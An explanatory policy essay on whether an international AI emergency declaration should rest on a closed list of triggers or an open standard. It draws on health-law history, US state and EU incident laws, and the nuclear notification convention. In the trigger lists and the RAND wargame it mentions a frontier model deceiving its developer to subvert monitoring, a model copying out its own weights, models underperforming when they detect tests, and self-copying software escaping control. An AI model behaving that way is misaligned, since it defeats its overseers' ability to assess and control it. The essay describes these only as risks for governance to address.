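# Closed-list versus open-ended criteria for declaring an international AI emergency

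## What an international emergency declaration does, and where AI stands

An international emergency declaration is a formal decision, by a body that states have authorised in advance, that an event in one or a few countries has become a matter for all states. Public health has had a procedure for this since 2007, when the rewritten International Health Regulations (IHR), the World Health Organization's binding rules on the international spread of disease, came into force. Artificial intelligence has no such procedure. Anyone drafting one has to decide whether the founding text should name the events that count as emergencies or set a general test and leave someone to apply it.

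In a hypothetical case, grain traders, millers and government buyers in thirty countries have handed their purchasing to AI agents that place orders on their own within limits the owners set. After a forecast of a poor harvest, the agents start bidding against one another. Within three days they have bought nearly all the wheat on the export market, much of it for buyers who do not need it, and importing countries are running short.

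Suppose the founding text has a closed list, meaning a complete set of named triggers, with four entries: theft of a leading AI model, AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, a cyberattack by AI on essential services, and loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily stop it. The wheat crisis matches none of them. Nobody stole a model, built a weapon or attacked a network, and every owner can switch off its own agent. But no owner wants to go first, because the first to stop buying goes without wheat. A body with only the list could not declare an emergency, however bad the crisis became, while one with an open-ended standard, such as "an extraordinary event with serious cross-border risk", could declare one that afternoon and ask every owner to switch off together.

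The general test has a drawback too, because it might be read to cover a cheap foreign model whose release alarms a rival government. The four-item list would plainly exclude such a model. A founding text could also combine the two, with a list and a clause covering unlisted events that meet a general test.

Three technical terms come up in nearly every proposed trigger. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes with each major release. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They hold its abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. A capability trigger is based on what a system can do, before any harm occurs, while an incident trigger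 is based on something that has happened, such as a theft or an attack.

### Notification, declaration and measures

Arguments about emergency powers often confuse three steps. Notification is the duty of a state or company to report an event to a designated body. Declaration is the formal decision that the event is an international emergency. Measures are the actions that follow, such as advice, shared information, money or, under a hypothetical AI treaty, an order to shut down a model.

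In health law, one step regularly happens without the others. Most events that states notify to the World Health Organization (WHO) never become declared emergencies. WHO can also learn of an outbreak from a source other than state notification and ask the state concerned to verify it; the state then has 24 hours to send a first reply. Without a declaration, a government may still restrict travel, within limits, in response to a specific public health risk, and WHO can issue standing advice on a long-running hazard.

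Criteria can miss a real emergency, or they can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless event. At the notification step a false alarm does little harm, because an official reads a report, asks some questions and closes the file. It makes sense to use broad criteria there, and perhaps also to name a few events that everyone must always report. At the declaration step the harm from a false alarm depends on the measures. If a declaration brings only advice, a mistaken one makes the declaring body lose some credibility and perhaps makes somebody lose some trade. If it obliged a company to switch off a model that hundreds of millions of people use, a mistaken one would do a lot of damage, and governments would presumably want tighter wording before they agreed to it. So a demand for "a closed list of AI emergencies" is hard to assess until its author explains which step the list governs and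 what follows when an event is on it.

### How the health rules work now

The IHR have 197 states parties. WHO's member states amended them in 2024, and the amendments took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025.

Under the amended text, a state must assess events on its territory with a flowchart, Annex 2. Each state must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and once it finds an event notifiable, it has 24 hours to tell WHO. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which prints the 2024 changes against the old wording, shows three routes through the flowchart. A state must notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). It must always apply four questions to events involving a longer list of diseases, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague,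 yellow fever, West Nile fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. It applies the same questions to any other event of potential international concern, even if the cause is unknown.

The questions are these:

- Is the event's impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

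Two yeses oblige the state to notify. Any two will do, so an unexpected event that is likely to provoke trade bans qualifies even if few people fall ill. (How accurately officials sort real events with these questions is a separate matter.)

In 2024, after COVID-19, governments made a small change to this flowchart. They added clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause as an example in its open-ended part, but did not add COVID-19 or any other disease to the four that states must always notify.

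The disease list plays almost no part in the declaration step. The general category of emergency is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), defined as "an extraordinary event" that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and that may require a coordinated international response. The definition contains no disease names and no threshold of cases, deaths or countries. Because a "public health risk" is a likelihood of harm, the Director-General, the head of WHO, can declare an emergency before the harm occurs.

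The Director-General alone makes the decision, and must consider five things:

- information from the affected state
- the Annex 2 flowchart
- the advice of the Emergency Committee
- scientific principles and the available evidence
- an assessment of the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with traffic

The flowchart is thus one of five inputs to the Director-General's decision. A state must notify WHO of a smallpox case, but the Director-General does not have to declare an emergency over it, and can declare one over a previously unknown disease.

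The affected state takes part in the procedure but cannot block a declaration. The Director-General first consults it on a preliminary view. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, the matter goes to the Emergency Committee anyway. The Director-General picks the committee's members from a standing roster of experts, and at least one should be a nominee of the affected state. That state may present its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement. The committee advises, the Director-General decides, and WHO must then send every state party the committee's views and a list of its members. Even with this procedure, WHO has faced some bitter disputes over when to declare.

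### What changes when the Director-General declares

When WHO declares an international emergency, the legal effects fall mostly on WHO itself. The declaration does not close borders, and WHO has no power to close them.

The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, for instance on screening travellers, tracing contacts or inspecting cargo. These are by definition "non-binding advice". The IHR's list of possible advice includes "no specific health measures are advised", so an emergency can in principle come with a recommendation to do nothing special to travellers. Governments may use their own law to go further than WHO advises, but if they turn travellers or goods away, or delay them for more than 24 hours, they must give WHO their reasons.

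Declaring an emergency also allows WHO to share information more widely. WHO normally does not make a state's notifications generally available to other states unless the notifying state agrees or certain conditions hold, such as confirmed international spread or a declared emergency. This function seems underrated. A state can report early with some confidence that its report will not immediately circulate, and once an emergency is declared, other governments' need to know outweighs that protection. An AI company with trade secrets, or a government with an intelligence interest in a stolen model, would care about the same arrangement, though whether it would carry over from health to AI is uncertain.

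Since the 2024 amendments, a declaration also requires WHO to work on fair access to vaccines, medicines and other health products while the emergency lasts.

Temporary recommendations expire automatically after three months. The Director-General can extend them by up to three months at a time, but not past the second annual meeting of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, after the declaration. The declaration itself has no fixed end date and lasts until the Director-General, after consulting the affected states and the committee, finds that the event no longer meets the definition.

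The 2024 amendments added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", for a PHEIC that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. The disease must have spread widely across several states, exceeded what their health systems can handle, and caused substantial social or economic disruption, though a high risk of any of these also satisfies that condition. It must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving whole governments and societies. After finding that a PHEIC exists, the Director-General decides by the same procedure whether it is also a pandemic emergency. Member states rejected a proposal for a tier below the PHEIC, an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency but still call for WHO's advice.

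The new tier is also open-ended. It adds conditions to a general test, which narrows the test without naming any disease. States could do the same for AI by keeping an open standard but making it harder to meet, an option that the contrast between a list and a standard tends to hide.

By the end of 2025, eleven states parties had rejected the 2024 amendments, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Canada. Seven of them did so only because their parliaments had to approve the amendments first, and they intend to withdraw their rejections after approval. In the meantime, a pandemic emergency declared by the Director-General would be a level of alert that those states had not agreed to recognise.

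### Two ways to copy health law

Proposals for AI emergency powers can borrow from either the notification step or the declaration step of the IHR, with quite different results. A proposal based on notification might require states or companies to always report a few named events, such as theft of a frontier model's weights, and to assess everything else using a short set of general questions. A proposal based on declaration might have a single official, advised by experts, apply a general test with no list of events. Both can fairly be called "modelled on health law", since supporters of named triggers can accurately cite the IHR's four listed diseases and supporters of discretion can accurately cite its definition of a PHEIC.

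The current IHR have no closed list at the declaration step. The older health regulations were based on a fixed list of diseases, which governments dropped in the 2005 revision. Limiting AI declarations to named triggers may still be a good idea, but the current IHR are not a precedent for it.

The analogy is also weaker at the notification step. An outbreak happens on a state's territory, among people whom that state's hospitals treat, so it is natural to make the state responsible for reporting it. With AI, a company will often be the first to know. In the wheat crisis, perhaps no single party would know, since each owner would see only its own orders and each government only the owners within its borders. Annex 2 is designed for a national authority that already knows of an event to assess, and for AI someone would first have to set up a way for such an authority to learn of events.

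### What exists for AI in December 2026

No international body has the power to declare an AI emergency, but two existing powers come close. The UN Security Council can find that any situation, including an AI event, threatens international peace, though any one of its five permanent members can block the finding. The Director-General of WHO could declare a health emergency if somebody used AI to design a pathogen and people fell ill, because the International Health Regulations (IHR) cover disease "irrespective of origin or source". One could argue that the theft of a model able to design pathogens is already a health event, since the IHR definition of an event includes "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". That reading seems a stretch, and it would not cover AI emergencies unrelated to disease.

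The UN has two new bodies for AI, but neither can declare an international emergency. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum in which every country has a voice, and that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

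A day earlier, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres had gone further, urging UN member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks and to back it with independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. These starting points do not include an emergency power. Openness about near misses would help with notification, and testing could supply evidence for a capability trigger, but a framework with both could still leave nobody with authority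 to declare an emergency.

Governments and the AI industry were both divided when Guterres spoke. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. In September, President Trump and a group of company leaders had agreed to rely mainly on self-regulation.

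The most detailed recent text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. Six governments and ten companies signed that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the text remained open to others. The copy that the Dutch government posted a day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine companies and nine governments, the added governments being Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* for the technology site The Next Web, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration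 lacked teeth.

The Paris text covers notification in the most detail. Macron listed better sharing of alerts after serious incidents as one of its three priorities. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning, and call rapid alert systems "essential", but they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information. States parties to the IHR have 24 hours to give notice of an event, whereas the Paris text sets no deadline and designates no body to receive reports.

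The wording on what to share covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents and other material precursor signals of serious harm". This is a short list followed by a general clause, though the signatories do not appear to have been trying to settle the question of criteria. Only the general clause could cover the wheat crisis, if the wording covers it at all.

Elsewhere the text gives a fuller list of risks that common evaluations should address, including cyber and CBRN misuse, growing autonomy, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and loss of control. But it never defines "frontier model", and nearly all its commitments depend on that term. This omission does little harm in a voluntary declaration, but in a trigger with legal consequences it would invite a dispute during an emergency.

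Developers who signed commit to mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. No outside body can order a company to use these mechanisms, and the text has no agreed event that would require their use. The commitment also excludes copies that have been stolen or that users have downloaded, so the mechanisms may not help with a stolen model, the first emergency on most people's lists.

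The Paris Call has no provision for declaring an emergency. The closest it has is an agreement on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be."

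## The case for a closed list of triggers

The Paris Call commits its signatories to shutdown mechanisms but names no event that would oblige anyone to use them. Supporters of a closed list want to fill that gap first. They think governments will give an outside body real power over AI only if they know, before signing, exactly when the body may use it. No AI emergency treaty exists yet, so supporters argue mostly by analogy with incident-reporting laws, proposed "red lines" for AI, and a 1986 nuclear convention.

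A parliament that ratifies a treaty with four named triggers knows what it is giving up and that everything else stays under national control, whereas a general test would commit it to accepting an official's future judgement about events that nobody has yet described. The difference probably matters most to the two countries that lead in AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If either government ever accepts an international emergency power, it seems more likely to accept one limited to a short list of triggers. Such a list is also easier to agree on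 before an emergency, when neither government knows whose model thieves will take first and each can accept "theft of a frontier model" as a fair entry. Agreement would be much harder once a theft from a particular company was in the news.

The argument from consent may be weak for a purely advisory AI declaration, though, because nearly every country accepted the open-ended IHR, under which a declaration brings only advice.

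Companies want to know what they must report, particularly when they can be fined for not reporting it. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will let the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million for each later one. A court would find it much easier to uphold a fine for concealing an event on a published list than one for failing to notice "an extraordinary event". An engineer on a night shift can check what she sees against a list of named events, but she would struggle to decide alone what is extraordinary. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, raised a similar objection to the first version of the act, saying it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements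 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A list also makes it harder for an official to stretch the text. A government that objects to a declaration can ask which entry the event falls under, and so can a court. A cheap foreign model that alarms a rival would fall under none. Drafters can also print exclusions next to the entries. California's law, for instance, excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. An international list would presumably include a similar exclusion for military AI. Critics will dislike that, but the exclusion would be public, whereas under a general test an official could make the same exclusion without announcing it, by never acting on military cases.

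Finally, a list lets officials act once they establish that a listed event happened, without debating how serious it is. Thieves who have a model's weights can make more copies within hours, before WHO's 48-hour consultation with an affected state would be over.

### Incident lists already in law

Several governments have written lists of this kind, though all of them govern notification and none leads to a declaration.

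California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

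1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

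The law also defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The casualty and damage figures matter for reporting only under the second and fourth entries, and a single injury is enough under the first and third.

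SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to an injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it, which is a surprising gap in a law about critical incidents.

Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must favour simple definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. These would also be good aims for an emergency trigger, but the review does not cover the four incidents.

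New York's RAISE Act uses the same four incidents and the same definition of catastrophic risk, but gives developers 72 hours to report them. Another law firm's summary, Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), says Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier New York State Senate text of the bill had a different list, which counted theft or escape of model weights as a "safety incident" if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Hochul objected to the bill's obligations in general and may not have had this clause in mind. Still, the final list is more precise but no longer includes the early trigger for theft.

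Congress could override both state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

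The European Union's AI Act has a broader list. Article 3(49), which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* reprints, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
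- serious harm to property or the environment

The third entry covers a whole body of law. Before using it as a trigger, a company would have to work out which obligations apply and what infringing each one would look like in its own data. A list like this is closed in form, but an official who reads fundamental rights broadly could count many different events under that entry.

The legal status of the European list depends on the product. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives reporting deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for other incidents. These duties are not yet in force because amendments in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central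 bank, Latvijas Banka, says reporting will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can meet it by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. Such breaches expressly include the copying-out of model weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself. The same theft might not be reportable at all under California's rules.

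### Capability triggers and incident triggers

These laws list only incident triggers, and most require someone to be harmed first. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that in SB 53, only the deception trigger works without confirmed harm. They think an earlier trigger is justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the danger and the damage. A stolen frontier model arguably meets all these conditions, since the developer knows about the theft but cannot see what the thief does next.

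Capability triggers can fire earlier still. The best-known examples come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines. Under the four that concern capabilities, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross the other lines. The fifth concerns conduct and bars systems from taking actions that unduly increase their own power and influence.

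The Global Call for AI Red Lines took up the idea in September 2025, when more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree internationally on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, governments have not done so. The call left the choice of lines to them, though its organisers suggested examples, including self-replication, AI control of nuclear weapons and social scoring. Some of these are bans on particular uses of AI. Social scoring in another country may be wrong, but it is hardly an international emergency, so some items would have to be removed from a list of red lines before it could serve as a list of emergency triggers.

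| Entry | Where it appears | Kind of trigger | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | SB 53, RAISE Act | Incident | Yes, death or injury |
| Theft of model weights | EU code of practice | Incident | No |
| Loss of control | SB 53, RAISE Act | Incident | Yes, death or injury |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert controls | SB 53, RAISE Act | Incident | No, but catastrophic risk must have risen |
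| Disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Act | Incident | Yes |
| Actions that unduly increase a system's power | Beijing red lines | Incident | No |
| Ability to self-copy or self-improve without approval | Beijing red lines | Capability | No |
| Ability to give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | Beijing red lines | Capability | No |

Capability triggers depend on tests, and people can argue about nearly every part of a test. For the weapons entry, testers cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so they might set two groups a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step of the work. One group uses the model, the other only the internet, and the gap between their results is the model's contribution. The gap will shrink if the second group is good at searching, and grow if testers give the model better tools. Testers must also judge how closely the harmless task resembles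 the real one. The result also depends on whether they use the version on sale, with its safeguards, or the unprotected version that a thief might run. The EU code deals with this by counting versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model. A model may also detect a test and underperform, as the code recognises, so a low score does not prove that the ability is absent.

If a high score could lead an international body to shut a model down, its developer would have a reason to test less rigorously, and the developer's government would have a reason to dispute anyone else's results. A trigger based on an ability would also be met continuously once many models had that ability, whereas a theft is a single event. The Beijing line on cyberattacks may already be met in this way, since the real incidents that Gomez and colleagues examine include a state-sponsored espionage campaign with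 AI assistance.

*AI risk thresholds* is a set of proposals from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. It accepts that early thresholds will be imperfect, and recommends interim ones for a model's ability to help synthesise biological agents, to replicate itself, and to alter and improve its own code, as well as an upper limit on the computing power used in training. It argues that regulators in radiology and food safety also rely on expert consensus where data are scarce, and that waiting for certainty would leave no standards in the meantime. This argument is persuasive for a threshold that leads to extra checks, but much less so for one that would close a service. The computing limit is the easiest part to verify, because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training, but it indicates a model's abilities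 only indirectly.

### The nuclear precedent

The main treaty precedent for a list is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not announce it publicly until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. States adopted the convention on 26 September, five months after the accident. They could move that fast partly because negotiators could work from voluntary guidelines on reportable events that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published in 1985.

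Article 1 combines a list with a test. The list covers six kinds of facility and activity:

- any nuclear reactor, wherever located
- any nuclear fuel cycle facility
- any radioactive waste management facility
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuels or radioactive wastes
- the manufacture, use, storage, disposal and transport of radioisotopes for agricultural, industrial, medical and research purposes
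- the use of radioisotopes to generate power in space objects

An accident at one of these must be reported only if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and the accident has caused or could cause a release across a border "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state concerned must then immediately notify the IAEA and any states that may be affected. The convention lists where a reportable accident can happen, but leaves open how severe it must be, because it does not define "radiological safety significance" or set a numerical threshold for it.

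Nuclear weapons are not on the list. Accidents with them fall under Article 3, which provides that states "may" give notice of nuclear accidents not on the list, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would do so voluntarily. Supporters of lists can fairly point out that the United States and the Soviet Union both signed within months, during the Cold War, and probably would not have signed a text that let someone else decide whether a weapons accident counted.

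The undefined phrase has caused trouble since. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope found in spent nuclear fuel. Most scientists who traced it pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied responsibility, and no state notified the IAEA of an accident. Reprocessing plants are clearly on the convention's list of facilities. But the levels that reached other European countries were too low to harm health, so even a state that admitted the release could have argued that the convention did not require it to report.

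An AI treaty could likewise list places and activities instead of events. It might cover any site that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and any server that holds a frontier model's weights. Companies could tell years ahead whether the list covered them. The treaty would still need a test for how bad an accident had to be, and "safety significance" would be at least as hard to define for AI as for radiation. Enforcement would also be harder, because a stolen model leaves no trace like fallout, which can expose a hidden accident by drifting over borders and setting off other countries' instruments, as it did in Sweden.

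### Red lines that activate a protocol

Chernobyl is also one of the cases Wilkinson and colleagues use to support their main argument, that durable international rules usually follow a disaster. They recommend drafting treaties now, with the scope and main obligations settled, so that they are ready for the next one. Their model is the US-led draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. That draft existed for years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

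Chatham House proposes that these agreements contain red lines for AI risk, agreed in advance, and that crossing one activate a set protocol, such as threat reporting when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. Governments would also prepare domestic emergency powers that switch on automatically under "specific, pre-defined 'trigger' conditions". These powers would let officials demand data quickly, temporarily restrict an AI system's operations, and open channels to other governments and bodies such as Interpol. Courts would limit the powers, and strict transparency rules would apply. Companies would coordinate shutdowns and security patches around the same red lines.

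This is the most developed version of the argument from speed, but it falls short of a case for a closed list. The paper leaves the choice of red lines to governments and does not propose to bar action on events outside them. It also proposes modular treaties, so that governments can match the components to the crisis they face, which implies some discretion at the time. One of its scenarios is a simultaneous failure across the major AI providers that takes down banking, health care and food distribution. That would be difficult to write as a red line, because it could happen without anyone doing anything forbidden.

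Even an "automatic" trigger requires someone to determine that its condition has been met. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. If a model were stolen, the trigger would therefore usually depend on a report from the developer, which would know that reporting the theft could lead to restrictions on its own product.

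## The case for an open-ended standard

Even with a closed list, an official has to decide whether a listed event has happened. Supporters of an open-ended standard would rather she judge how dangerous the event is than which entry it belongs under.

On the first day of a crisis, an official working from a closed list may not be able to tell which entry applies. Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, expects the first signs of an AI emergency to look in many cases like a generic outage or security failure. In his December 2025 TIME op-ed, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, he imagines a morning when card payments fail and ambulances drive to the wrong addresses. Governments would learn only later, if at all, that AI had played a material part.

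RAND, a US research institute, built a wargame around a crisis like this, which the newsletter *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025) summarised. A cyberattack cripples American infrastructure and kills dozens of people, with no obvious culprit. The suspects include China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and each would call for a radically different response. After a week, intelligence agencies conclude that the attacker is autonomous software that copies itself. Real investigators might need more or less time. The hypothetical four-item list covers cyberattacks by AI and loss of control, but until the agencies reported, nobody could have shown that either had occurred. A government that did not want a declaration could have spent the week arguing for a human culprit. A body with a general test could have declared an emergency as soon as the damage threatened other countries.

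WHO made a similar argument in 2004 for extending the new health regulations to chemical and radiological releases as well as infections. It told governments that such releases often show up first as symptoms, sometimes before anyone knows the cause (Fidler 2005, *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*). Rules limited to known infections would have slowed the response.

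A supporter of lists could reply that drafters should list effects instead of causes, with an entry such as "failure of essential services in several countries at once". WHO tried a very similar approach in the late 1990s, and it did not work. The longer history that includes this attempt is the best evidence for an open-ended standard.

### How the disease list failed

Governments relied on a closed list of diseases for more than a century before they gave it up. The first international sanitary conference, in Paris in 1851, discussed cholera, plague and yellow fever. When the World Health Assembly adopted the International Sanitary Regulations in 1951, replacing 12 earlier agreements, the list had six "quarantinable diseases", which were those three plus smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. The Assembly renamed the rules the International Health Regulations in 1969. In 1981, after smallpox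 had been eradicated, it took the disease off the list, which left the three discussed in 1851.

In those thirty years the Assembly did not add any diseases. It could have, because under WHO's constitution a change to the regulations binds every member state that does not reject it, without the usual wait for ratification. Governments had mostly lost interest. Rich countries had brought infections under control at home with clean water, vaccines and antibiotics, and WHO was focusing on fighting disease at its source in poorer countries.

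The choice of diseases had never been neutral either. Fidler argues that the list reflected the trade worries of European and North American governments, which feared infections arriving from Asia and the Middle East. Until 1926, the main convention included no disease historically common in Europe. An AI list would presumably have a similar bias if the leading AI countries drafted it. It would obviously include theft of their companies' models but might omit harm that those companies' products do abroad.

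AIDS appeared in the same year that smallpox left the list. No state had a duty to report AIDS, and officials considered adding it but decided not to. Meanwhile, some governments began to demand certificates from travellers showing that they were free of it. WHO objected that the regulations allowed governments to require only the health documents named in them. Fidler finds this reading unpersuasive because it would have outlawed certificates, even scientifically sound ones, for any new disease. Most governments ignored WHO's objection anyway. The list therefore failed to bring in reports of the new disease or to give WHO control over how governments reacted to it.

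The list was only part of the problem, because governments also routinely hid outbreaks of listed diseases. A report of cholera, for example, could cost them trade and tourists. Officials gave this as one reason for not adding AIDS to the list. The old regulations let WHO act only on what the affected government told it, so it could not easily expose concealment. Only once, over cholera in Guinea in 1970, did it publish news of an outbreak without the government's report, and the Director-General admitted that the regulations did not support doing so. Fidler still thinks that if the old system failed for any single reason, it was the disease-specific approach. Supporters of lists can fairly answer that a general test does nothing to stop a government from hiding a listed disease.

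A separate reform helped address the concealment of outbreaks. From 1997 WHO ran a network that collected reports from laboratories, electronic discussion groups and the media, and checked them in confidence with the country concerned. By January 2001 it had investigated 745 reports, according to WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2001). Many of the outbreaks it followed were of diseases not on the list, such as meningitis and anthrax. The network's work supports an open-ended standard by showing how much a three-disease list left out, but it also weakens the case for one, because WHO could do a good deal about unlisted diseases before anyone changed the law.

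### Listing symptoms instead of causes

In May 1995 the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to revise the regulations. Experts who met that December proposed replacing the three diseases with syndromes, groups of symptoms that occur together whatever their cause. A January 1998 draft named five: acute haemorrhagic fever and acute respiratory, diarrhoeal, jaundice and neurological syndromes. It also included "other notifiable syndromes". A state would have had to report a cluster if it was of "urgent international public health importance", and the draft listed five signs of such importance, including fast spread, an unexpectedly high death rate and a high political or media profile.

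WHO tested syndrome reporting in 22 countries in a pilot that ended in 1999. It concluded that syndromes could be useful inside a national health system but did not belong in binding international rules, because countries had found them difficult to report and WHO could not link them to preset rules for controlling their spread.

That last problem would probably recur with AI. Supporters of lists value them largely because a named event can activate a prepared response. Someone who knows that a disease is yellow fever knows to control mosquitoes, whereas "acute jaundice" could also mean hepatitis from dirty water. Similarly, if payment systems failed in four countries at once, officials might need to patch software, disconnect a network or shut down a model, depending on the cause. With a list of symptoms, officials would learn of a problem sooner but lose much of the benefit of having a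 list.

By early 2001, rather than return to a list of diseases, WHO was proposing that states report any public health risk of urgent international importance and use a "decision tree" to recognise one. A disease list might serve as "a supplementary guide". WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2002) reported that by the end of 2002 the organization had worked out criteria with a Swedish government institute and was testing them with member states. The work was slow, and WHO moved its original completion target of May 1998 four times. Supporters of lists can point out that states agreed the list-based nuclear convention within months of Chernobyl.

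### SARS and the compromise of 2005

SARS, a new disease, spread from China to other countries in 2003. The International Health Regulations then in force did not cover it. WHO responded anyway, using information from unofficial sources and issuing advice on travel and outbreak management, and the World Health Assembly endorsed its actions. In *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* (2008), Mary Whelan, the Irish diplomat who chaired the final negotiations, credits SARS with making the revision of the regulations urgent. She recalls that one case in any city was enough to seriously damage its commerce.

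In January 2004 WHO published its first complete draft of the revised International Health Regulations. The draft named no diseases, and states would decide what to report by answering the four general questions that are still in Annex 2. In regional meetings, some governments strongly wanted a fixed list of diseases that every state must report, while others wanted no list at all. As a compromise, WHO put a short list into the next draft, in September 2004. WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005) contains that version. States were to apply the flowchart to events whatever their cause, but it now also included a question about whether the event involved a notifiable disease.

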